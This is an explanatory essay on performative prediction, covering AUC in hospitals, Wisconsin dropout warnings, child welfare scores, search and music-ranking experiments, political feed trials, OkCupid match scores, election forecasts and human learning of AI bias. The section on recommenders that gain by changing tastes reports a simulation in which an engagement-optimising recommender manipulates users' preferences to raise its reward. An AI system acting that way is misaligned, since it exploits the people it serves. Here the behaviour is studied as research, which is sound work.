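The opposite can happen when a hospital uses a model to decide whom to help. Suppose it predicts which patients will soon have to come back after going home. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 return, as do 10 of 100 low-risk patients, and the AUC is 0.70. The hospital then arranges follow-up visits for the high-risk group, and only 10 of them return. The AUC falls to 0.50, so the model seems no better than guessing, although it has prevented 30 readmissions. (These numbers are also invented.)

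Retraining would make things worse. In the new records, both groups have a 10% risk, so the new model predicts the same risk for both and the hospital stops the visits. Forty high-risk patients then return, the next model predicts different risks again, and the visits resume. To avoid this, the hospital could record who received a visit and predict each patient's risk with and without one.

In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a change in AUC shows whether a model helped or harmed patients, but how to interpret the change depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

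| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row and the readmission example is in the last. Data from real hospitals are harder to interpret because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before they had the model, and the mix of patients may change for reasons unrelated to it.

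### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A school warning system is meant to work like the readmission model. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about middle-school students and their schools to estimate each student's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. The state recommended that schools help the high-risk group first. If they did and the help worked, being labelled high risk would make a student more likely to graduate.

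Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested this with data on about 215,000 students. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But these figures don't show whether the labels affected graduation.

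To find out, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff between labels, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. They included only districts that had logged on to see the scores at least once a year. Students who narrowly received a high-risk label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those who narrowly received a moderate-risk one. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to compare. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points, which could also be due to chance.

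An effect of five points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. So the study found no firm evidence that the warnings worked, but it doesn't show that they failed.

Some students feared that the labels would do harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student said of children labeled high-risk, "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expected less of these students, the effect could be the reverse of the one at Oak School. The confidence interval makes a large net harm from the high-risk label unlikely, at least near the cutoff, but the label may still have discouraged some students while helping others.

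The system's AUC was 0.80, below an early estimate of 0.86, and its scores were too pessimistic. White students with a predicted chance of graduating of about 35%, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. If the warnings had prevented dropouts, they could have caused both problems, but the scores were too pessimistic for that to be a likely explanation.

The effect may have been small because schools didn't know what to do with the scores. About two-thirds of districts regularly logged on, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether schools gave high-risk students little extra help or gave them help that didn't work. A federal trial of early warning systems in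 73 schools also had limited results. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not.

They also question whether schools needed individual scores. Of the students a model identified as at risk using only facts about schools and districts, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of a same-sized group identified by a model that also used facts about each student. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. They see finding help that works as a harder problem than identifying which students need it.

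Any feedback loop through student outcomes would have been slow. The state retrained its models every year, but it had to wait for students to reach graduation age before it could train on their outcomes. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, used students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. If the warnings worked, the traits that triggered them would have started to look less risky only about five years later.

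### When child welfare workers ignore the score

Nobody recorded how schools in Wisconsin used the scores, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of the meetings where decisions were made. In these meetings, teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. A new tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the score, and told them to look at it only after their initial discussion.

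The transcripts cover 207 reports. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both cases, the team had planned to drop the report but pursued it because of its high score (16 and 20).

Workers were pleased when a score matched their own judgment, and they found scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score didn't match their judgment, they usually looked for flaws in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history and used no information from the current report. One team dropped a report despite a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

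Because the scores changed so few decisions, they had little opportunity to affect what happened to these children. There was also no outcome feedback loop at that stage, because the developers had trained the model on records from the Denver area that excluded Douglas County. But this evidence comes from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

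Scores have had more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

A tool can also help even if workers don't follow its scores. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access to an algorithm. The workers examined other information more carefully and focused their investigations on children in greater danger, regardless of the predicted risk. A study that looks for a link between scores and decisions, as Eiermann and colleagues did, could miss this kind of effect.

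### What decides the direction

As with prison sentences, the effect of a high score depends on how much it changes what people do and how their actions affect the predicted outcome, so the same prediction can have opposite effects depending on who uses it. A lender that responded to a high predicted risk by cutting the interest rate would make default less likely. Doctors who responded to a poor prognosis with more intensive treatment might save the patient, and would at least learn more about whether the prognosis was right.

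Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-defeating also depends on which outcome the tool predicts. Suppose a child welfare agency places a high-risk child in foster care and this prevents further abuse. The placement makes a prediction of foster care come true but a prediction of abuse turn out false. An agency that judged the tool by its accuracy would count the first prediction as a success and the second as an error, even though both led to the same decision.

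## Do recommendation systems find out what people like, or change it?

Recommendation systems both find out what people like and change it, but the evidence that they change what people click is much stronger than the evidence that they change tastes or beliefs. Moving a search result down one place can reduce its clicks by almost half. Changing what people see in a social media feed for a week can shift their political feelings slightly. Research on whether years of recommendations change what people enjoy still relies mostly on theory and simulation.

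### From prediction to click and back

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a platform much like the earlier video site, except that it predicts something closer to revenue, such as how long each viewer will watch each channel. It puts the channels with the highest predictions at the top. Viewers click on those channels more because they see them first and may trust the platform's choices. The platform then trains its next model on what they watched.

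The difficulty is that people may click on the top item because they like it or because it is at the top, and the record looks the same either way. Suppose a site displays two videos, A and B, and 60% of the people who compare them prefer B. Other visitors don't compare them and click whichever is on top. The table shows what 100 visitors would click if 40 of them did this, and if only 10 did. (The numbers are invented.)

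| Visitors who click whatever is on top | Clicks when A is on top | Clicks when B is on top |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | A 64, B 36 | A 24, B 76 |
| 10 of 100 | A 46, B 54 | A 36, B 64 |

Now suppose the site always moves the video with more clicks to the top. If 40 in 100 visitors click the top video regardless, whichever video starts there stays there. A site that started with A on top would then have records suggesting that people prefer A, even though more of them prefer B. If only 10 in 100 do so, B gets more clicks even from the lower position, and the site moves it to the top. This simple recommender reliably finds out which video people prefer only if fewer than about 17 in 100 visitors click whatever is on top.

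The claim that recommenders change their users could mean that they change what users click, what they like, or what they believe, and each of these needs different evidence. To test for a change in clicks, researchers can show the same items in a random order and count the clicks on each position. But someone who clicks on a lentil soup recipe because it is listed first doesn't necessarily like lentils any more than before. To test for a change in tastes, researchers would have to see what people choose later, when no recommender is arranging the options, and compare them with similar people who had used a different recommender. To test for a change in beliefs, they have to ask people what they think.

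### Hit songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much a song's existing popularity makes it more popular. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

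The researchers divided the second group at random into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, neither a song's quality nor its audience could explain why it became a hit in one world and flopped in another. The researchers measured each song's appeal separately, using the choices of the group that saw no counts.

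In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts, and the same song often did much better in one world than in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This resembles Laufer's urn, in which identical defendants end up with very different risk scores because of luck in their first few assessments.

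In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the site listed them in a single column with the most popular at the top, as a very simple recommender would. Success became more unequal and less predictable. But the second experiment changed the layout as well as the order, and participants could still see the counts, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from position alone. The counts are more like the ratings that many sites display for users to read than like a recommender's ordering.

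Salganik and colleagues also point out that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree about what is good. A company usually has records from only one world. A model trained on those records could accurately predict which songs people download in that world. The company might then conclude that it had discovered the public's taste, even though the same method would have led it to a different taste in another world.

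*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) went further by showing 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as in Merton's story of the bank. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the false ranking did not fulfil itself for the market as a whole. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall. Such a drop could alert a company to a bad ranking, even if its records for most individual songs seemed to confirm that ranking.

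*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers one explanation for the recovery. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the one they think is best. When enough people judge for themselves, an early mistake doesn't last, because their choices make the better option look more popular and lead others to choose it. That option can eventually overtake the rest from far behind. The process in the second row of the table above is similar.

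These experiments are good evidence that popularity can influence choices, but weaker evidence that it changes taste. Participants heard a song before downloading it, so a download is a better sign of liking than a click on a title, but people may also download a song because others did. Each person could take part in the first study only once, so it can't show whether anyone's taste in music changed.

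### Swapping search results

A search engine also predicts what people want and puts it at the top. How much this can redirect clicks became a legal question in 2017, when the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, and put its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

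Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone or make one of six changes:

- swap the first and second results;
- swap the first and third;
- swap the second and third;
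- hide the shopping boxes;
- hide the shopping boxes and the advertisements at the top;
- hide both and also swap the first two results.

If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement again, so they wouldn't notice the order changing. The extension recorded the position of each click, but not what people had searched for.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension and made about 45,600 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, a drop of well over half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

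Ads and boxes also affected what people clicked. On pages with a shopping box, the box took about 22% of clicks, mostly from the ordinary results. On the same pages, adding ads and boxes and moving the top result down one place together cut that result's clicks by 66%.

In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the rankings they tested as close to stable points. If Google ranked results only by their raw clicks, it could have started with its second-best result on top and found no reason to change the order. But Google's preferred result got more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position, so Google's ranking contained information about what people wanted.

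The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so they may not be typical, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. A more serious limit is the method's assumption that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what people do in the next. That is reasonable for small, occasional changes, but if a search engine kept putting worse results on top, users might learn to look further down or go elsewhere. An experiment on Bing that featured in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users.

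### How much power does a platform have?

Performative power is how far a firm can change its users' data or behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as follows. Let *z(u)* be the data about user *u* under the current algorithm, such as how long they watch a certain kind of video. Let *z_f(u)* be the data there would be if the firm switched to algorithm *f*. Then

*P* is the largest value, over all the algorithms *f* that the firm could use, of the expected distance between *z(u)* and *z_f(u)*, averaged over users.

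The definition of performative power doesn't require knowing why users respond as they do or what the firm is trying to achieve. But the amount of power a firm has depends on which users, which changes and which behaviour an investigator chooses to consider. For example, a platform could have a great deal of power over which videos people watch tonight and little over how they vote.

In the search experiment, each search counts as a separate user, and *z* is 1 if the person clicks on Google's preferred result and 0 if not. Swapping the first two results lowered the average *z* from 0.43 to 0.24, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.19. Swapping the first and third results raises this minimum to 0.27.

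The true value could be higher for two reasons. Google could make larger changes than the researchers did. The definition also counts every search whose outcome changes, while the experiment measured only the net loss of clicks. If a swap made the preferred result lose a click in 25 of 100 searches and gain one in 6 others, the net loss would be 19 clicks, even though 31 searches had changed.

Even a small update to a ranking algorithm can have this effect. If two results have almost the same score, a tiny change in how the algorithm calculates scores will swap them. Hardt and colleagues use this to derive lower bounds on performative power from existing measurements of position effects.

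To find out what this means for a rival business, an investigator also needs to know how much of its traffic comes from the search engine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a hypothetical example in which 80% of a site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is one of the top two results. If moving the site down and adding boxes would take away about 53% of those clicks, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. The 53% was reduced from the 66% loss above, which the researchers measured on the 3% of searches that triggered a shopping box, so the calculation suits a price-comparison site better than most others.

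A firm's performative power also limits how far it can steer its users. Hardt and colleagues proved, under some conditions on the loss function, that a firm with little performative power can't do much better than fit its model to the data it already has. A firm with more power may gain by changing its users. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it personalises its decisions. Two firms that offer interchangeable services have none, because users who dislike one firm's algorithm can switch to the other. Few real platforms are interchangeable, since people can't take their contacts and viewing histories with them when they switch.

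### Training on one's own recommendations

The experiments so far measured how position or popularity affects choices, but they did not follow a personalised recommender as engineers retrained it on those choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated that process with 100 artificial users.

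Each user has fixed tastes, so each item has a fixed value to that user. Users can roughly predict how much they will enjoy an item, but they also favour items near the top of the list. To be chosen over the top item, the item in second place has to look about 1.7 times as good, and the item in tenth place about 6.3 times as good. New items keep arriving, and at every step each user chooses one item they haven't chosen before.

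The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended items at random and an "ideal" one that had access to everyone's true tastes. They trained each of the four either once or after every step, and measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped. If two users have each chosen ten items and have five in common, they have chosen fifteen different items between them, so the overlap is 5/15, or one third.

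Some overlap in users' choices is a good sign, because people with similar tastes should choose similar things. But when the researchers retrained the recommenders repeatedly, all four made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without making them better off. Users who became most like their neighbours tended to get less value from their choices. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike at first, but the effect faded.

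Retraining can have this effect because the training data doesn't include the reasons two users made the same choice. If the system recommends the same film to both and they watch it, the new data makes them look more similar than they are. The retrained model then gives them even more similar recommendations.

A company might not notice the problem when it tests its system. If it tests new recommenders on records that an old one helped to create, the test favours those that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues warn that this may also affect academic research. Many researchers use film ratings from MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on what similar users liked, so methods of that kind will probably do well on its data.

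The simulation shows that people's behaviour can become more uniform even if their tastes stay the same. Someone who looked only at records of their behaviour could easily mistake this for a change in taste. The simulation assumes that tastes never change, so it isn't evidence that recommenders change them. How strong the effect is on real platforms depends on how closely real users resemble the simulated ones, who always choose exactly one item and never get bored with a run of similar items.

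### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

A recommender designed to get only the next click may change people's tastes by accident, but one designed to maximize engagement over a long period can get more of it by changing them. Imagine a viewer who clicks on 5 cooking videos a week if the site recommends cooking, and on 4 political videos if it recommends politics. After a week of politics, she becomes more interested and clicks on 8 a week. A system that maximizes clicks for the current week will recommend cooking, but over four weeks cooking brings 20 clicks and politics brings 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28. A system that learns by trial and error which recommendations lead to the most clicks over a month could find this strategy even if no engineer intended to make her more political.

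Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes they expect the platform to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

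The table shows how much value users got from their choices, judged in three ways. The last column uses the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, the researchers' rough substitute for having no recommender. Higher numbers are better, but the units have no everyday meaning.

| What the recommender aims for | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
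|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that optimized for long-term engagement looks best by the usual measure because users liked what they got by the standards they had at the time, but it was worth nothing to them by their original standards. The penalty mostly solved this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The system that optimized only one step ahead also shifted tastes, though less, so avoiding long-term goals doesn't remove the problem.

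To apply the penalty, a platform has to predict how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to do this, using only records a platform could have of what it recommended and what people chose. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the score of the worst one, a long-term system trained against this model without a penalty. Its estimated total across the three columns was 7.17, but its actual total was 3.36.

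This demonstrates what could happen in a world that was deliberately built so that a recommender would do better by changing people's tastes. In other settings it might not. The researchers also accept that changes in taste aren't always bad. If a platform introduces someone to opera and she comes to love it, her original tastes are a poor guide to whether the introduction did her any good. A recommender designed to keep everyone's tastes exactly as they were would also be harmful. Random recommendations aren't a natural baseline, since people without a recommender would still be influenced by friends, critics and advertisements.

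Field evidence on tastes is much weaker. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative or unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Following users for years through a platform's records wouldn't be enough, because someone who watches more cooking videos every month may have come to like cooking, or the platform may be offering her more of them. A convincing test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for many months, then let them all choose from the same unranked catalogue. If the groups' choices still differed, the recommenders would have changed something in the users.

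### Political feeds

Researchers have run experiments on how recommendation systems affect people's beliefs. Many people suspect a feedback loop in which users respond to posts that match their politics, the platform shows them more such posts, and they become more hostile to the other side. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation and often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

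*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier trials of changes to people's feeds, which had mixed results. During the 2020 American election, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed how much people saw from sources on their own side, or showed them the newest posts first instead of using the platform's ranking. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In other large trials, researchers changed feeds to try to reduce polarisation, for example by showing people more from the other side. Some of these trials reduced it and others increased it.

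Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these changes were too blunt, because posts from either party can be civil or vicious. They instead changed what people saw according to what the posts said. In July and August 2024, they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of these. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

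After three days without changes, the extension rearranged feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that agreed with the user's politics. In each experiment, a comparison group kept its normal feed. In all, 1,256 people finished the experiments.

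| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |

The final version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, detected no difference between the parties. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

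This is good evidence that the content of a feed can affect political feelings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth after the experiment is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the shifts, about two degrees, to about three years of the historical rise in hostility between American parties. The study doesn't show how long the shifts last, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment. By then, the effects on the anger and sadness they reported while scrolling were no longer detectable.

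The results from X and from Facebook are compatible. The X trial tested whether hostile posts affect people, while the 2020 trials tested whether particular changes to ranking or sources do. Hostile posts could affect people even if those changes barely altered how many they saw. The X trial gives little support for estimating the effect of X's own algorithm by counting the hostile posts it adds and scaling the trial's results, because a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% decrease. Each added post may have had a larger effect because the added posts all agreed with the user's politics, or the similarity may be partly due to chance.

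The trial also gives only partial support for the suspected feedback loop. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, so a platform that ranks by engagement will probably show more politics, including hostile politics. But hostile political posts didn't get more engagement than moderate ones, and changing the number of hostile posts had no clear effect on how often people reposted or liked posts, or how long they spent on X. A platform that learns from engagement might therefore have little reason to favour hostility over ordinary political argument, and might lose little by reducing hostility.

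### Why a week can't settle the effect of years

Suppose each week of hostile posts makes people two degrees colder, but half of the accumulated change disappears every week. The total will never exceed four degrees. If only a tenth disappears each week, it will grow to almost twenty. After the first week, both groups are two degrees colder, so a one-week trial can't tell a small passing effect from a large lasting one. (These numbers are invented too.)

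The people in these trials had also used social media before. Removing hostile posts for a week shows how quickly feelings recover, which may have little to do with how they formed. Years of such posts could have made someone hostile, and that hostility could last long after the posts stop. So neither the null results from 2020 nor the result from X shows whether the platforms' algorithms had polarised anyone before the trials.

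Short trials may also prevent a feedback loop from forming. The extension on X followed a fixed rule and didn't learn from what participants clicked. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, training a recommender once had a small effect that soon faded, whereas the effect of repeated training kept growing. An experiment with a fixed ranking rule is like training once, but commercial platforms are more like repeated training.

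### Changing one feed or everyone's

Most of these experiments change what some users see and leave everyone else's feed unchanged. This works well if one person's feed doesn't affect another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider that a safe assumption for clicks on search advertisements over a short period, because people don't see each other's clicks. It is much less safe on a social network, where users write posts for each other. If a calmer feed makes someone write calmer posts, her friends in the comparison group will see them, and the difference between the groups will shrink.

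Content creators also respond to the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues note that video makers may change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher, and that a platform could make its predictions easier by rewarding channels whose videos are all alike. They therefore define a separate version of performative power for how much a platform can change what creators produce. Chaney and colleagues point out that companies such as Netflix and Amazon use records of what people watch to decide what to make. A recommender can therefore affect which films are made, as well as which ones people find.

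Trials that change a few hundred feeds miss all of this. A political commentator might have a million readers, 300 of whom are in a trial that hides hostile posts. She would lose at most 300 readers for those posts and wouldn't notice. If the platform hid them from everyone, she would lose most of her audience, and might become more civil, move to another platform, or learn to phrase her insults so that the language model doesn't detect them. Hiding the posts from everyone could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than it did in the trial, or even the opposite effect.

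The music market experiments avoided part of this problem because the researchers randomised whole worlds and let each develop separately. Participants could influence each other within a world without affecting the comparison between worlds. But the set of songs was fixed, so bands couldn't record new ones to suit the rankings. To measure this kind of response too, a social network would have to use different algorithms in communities with few links between them, for long enough that people could adapt what they post.

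## What happens when people read the forecast or advice themselves?

In experiments, people's ratings, messages and judgements shift towards the predictions they read. Election forecasts may also discourage some people from voting, though the evidence for that is weaker. Researchers don't yet know whether advice from language models makes people's opinions more alike.

People who see a prediction can react to it directly, which a borrower can't do if she never sees the score that sets her interest rate. They may anchor on the prediction, which is psychologists' term for treating a number as a starting point for one's own judgement and staying too close to it. They may try more or less hard because of what they expect to happen. They may also change their plans because they know that others have seen the same forecast, as when savers hear that their bank is likely to fail.

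### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some film sites show users a predicted rating when they are about to give their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues altered some of these predictions. Users' ratings moved towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate, although users could detect systems that manipulated their predictions.

This may affect only the measurement, since a viewer can enjoy a film as much as before and still rate it higher. But the site uses the ratings to make later recommendations, and Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang (2019) warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that distorted ratings contaminate that data.

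The harm from this depends on how strongly people anchor on the prediction. Suppose viewers would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the site predicts 4 and they move a quarter of the way towards it, to 3.25. The site records an error of 0.75 stars instead of 1, so its prediction looks more accurate than it was. If it then shows the next viewers 3.25, they give the film about 3.06, and the ratings soon approach 3, so anchoring of this strength delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. The risk is greater if someone keeps submitting false ratings, because genuine users' ratings will then drift towards the false ones.

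### False match scores

The dating site OkCupid calculates a match percentage for two people from their answers to questions, giving more weight to the questions they care about. The company found that this percentage was good at predicting who would exchange messages and contact details. OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that he had still worried the percentage worked only because the site told people it did.

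In an experiment, OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. Malysz (2016) gives the results in *OKCupid*. A conversation here means an exchange of at least four messages.

| Score shown to pairs with a true match of 30% | Chance of a first message | Chance that a first message became a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.2% | about 10% |
| 90% | 16.9% | 17% |

The false score doubled the overall chance of a conversation (the product of the two columns) from about 1.4% to 2.9%. OkCupid also told some pairs with a true match of 90% that it was only 30%, and their first messages became conversations 16% of the time (Refinery29, 2014). So bad matches shown a high score did about as well as good matches shown a low one. Conversations were most common when the score was both high and true.

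*Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) describes the fullest version of the test, in which the site showed pairs a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time. This is a good design because it separates the effect of seeing the score from the effect of compatibility. But Rudder didn't publish sample sizes, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

He concluded that the suggestion of compatibility makes people like each other, but four messages are weak evidence of that. One user replied under his post that she had sat through two-hour dates with matches above 90% who bored her, because the high score made her hope things would improve. The score changed her behavior without making her like them. She trusted it because she believed OkCupid normally reported scores honestly, so false scores would probably stop influencing people if OkCupid showed them to everyone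 for long enough.

### Win probabilities and turnout

Election forecasters often publish both a candidate's chance of winning and the expected share of the vote. The two numbers can give different impressions of the same race. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, asked 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race in which an expected vote of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, on average. People who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Those who saw the chance of winning were also more certain who would win.

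Although someone who is sure of the result has less reason to vote, about 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Saying they would vote took no effort, so the researchers also ran a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players saw a forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team, which made it more likely to win. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

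When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points. At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the forecast vote share had no clear effect, but these forecasts ranged only from 40% to 60%, so this was a weaker test.

The game is good evidence that forecasts can change a decision that costs something, but much weaker evidence about real elections, where people also vote out of duty or habit. Gelman (2020) reviews the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. They did put the candidate's chance at only about 70% after seeing 87%, but they also greatly overestimated her share of the vote. Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question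 with Lucy Shen, found that forecasts had no significant effect on whether 854 people intended to vote. Westwood and his co-authors replied that stated intentions can't reveal an effect when almost everyone says they will vote. Gelman doubts that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but thinks even a small effect could matter in a close election. He says he doesn't know whether forecasts have ever changed a result.

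A forecast that lowers turnout can defeat itself only if it keeps more of the leader's supporters at home than the opponent's. In the game, players voted less whether their team was likely to win or likely to lose, and if turnout falls equally on both sides, the leader still wins. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts kept more of Hillary Clinton's supporters at home in 2016, because the sites that published her chances had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Michigan by 0.2% of the vote, so she would have won the state if turnout among her supporters had been about 0.4% higher. The narrow margin doesn't show that forecasts reduced their turnout.

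Urminsky also argues that the effect partly limits itself, because a forecast near 50% misleads people less, and many people would have to abstain to overturn a lopsided race. This is reassuring only if forecasts correctly identify which races are close, and in 2016 they gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning.

Westwood and colleagues cite a study of real elections in French overseas territories, which used to vote after exit polls had come out. This lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. But exit polls leave little doubt about who has won, so a forecast published weeks earlier probably has a smaller effect.

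### Learning a bias from an AI

An election forecast is about a single event, but people may ask an AI system for advice hundreds of times. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people gradually start making the same mistakes as the AI.

Researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

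The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad", the most accurate prediction would be "sad" every time. The network did exactly this when the researchers trained it on answers like that, but it didn't exaggerate the bias when they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each one they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't simply copying it.

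Another group saw answers from people instead of the network and didn't become more biased, partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because participants gave them less weight. When an answer disagreed with theirs, participants changed their minds 33% of the time if it came from the AI and 11% if it came from a person. Telling participants that the AI was a person reduced its influence, and telling them that human answers came from an AI increased the influence of those answers.

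The network had learned to predict how people would answer, and its predictions changed their answers, so this is performative prediction even though the faces stayed the same. But Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the third group's answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing if the loop repeated.

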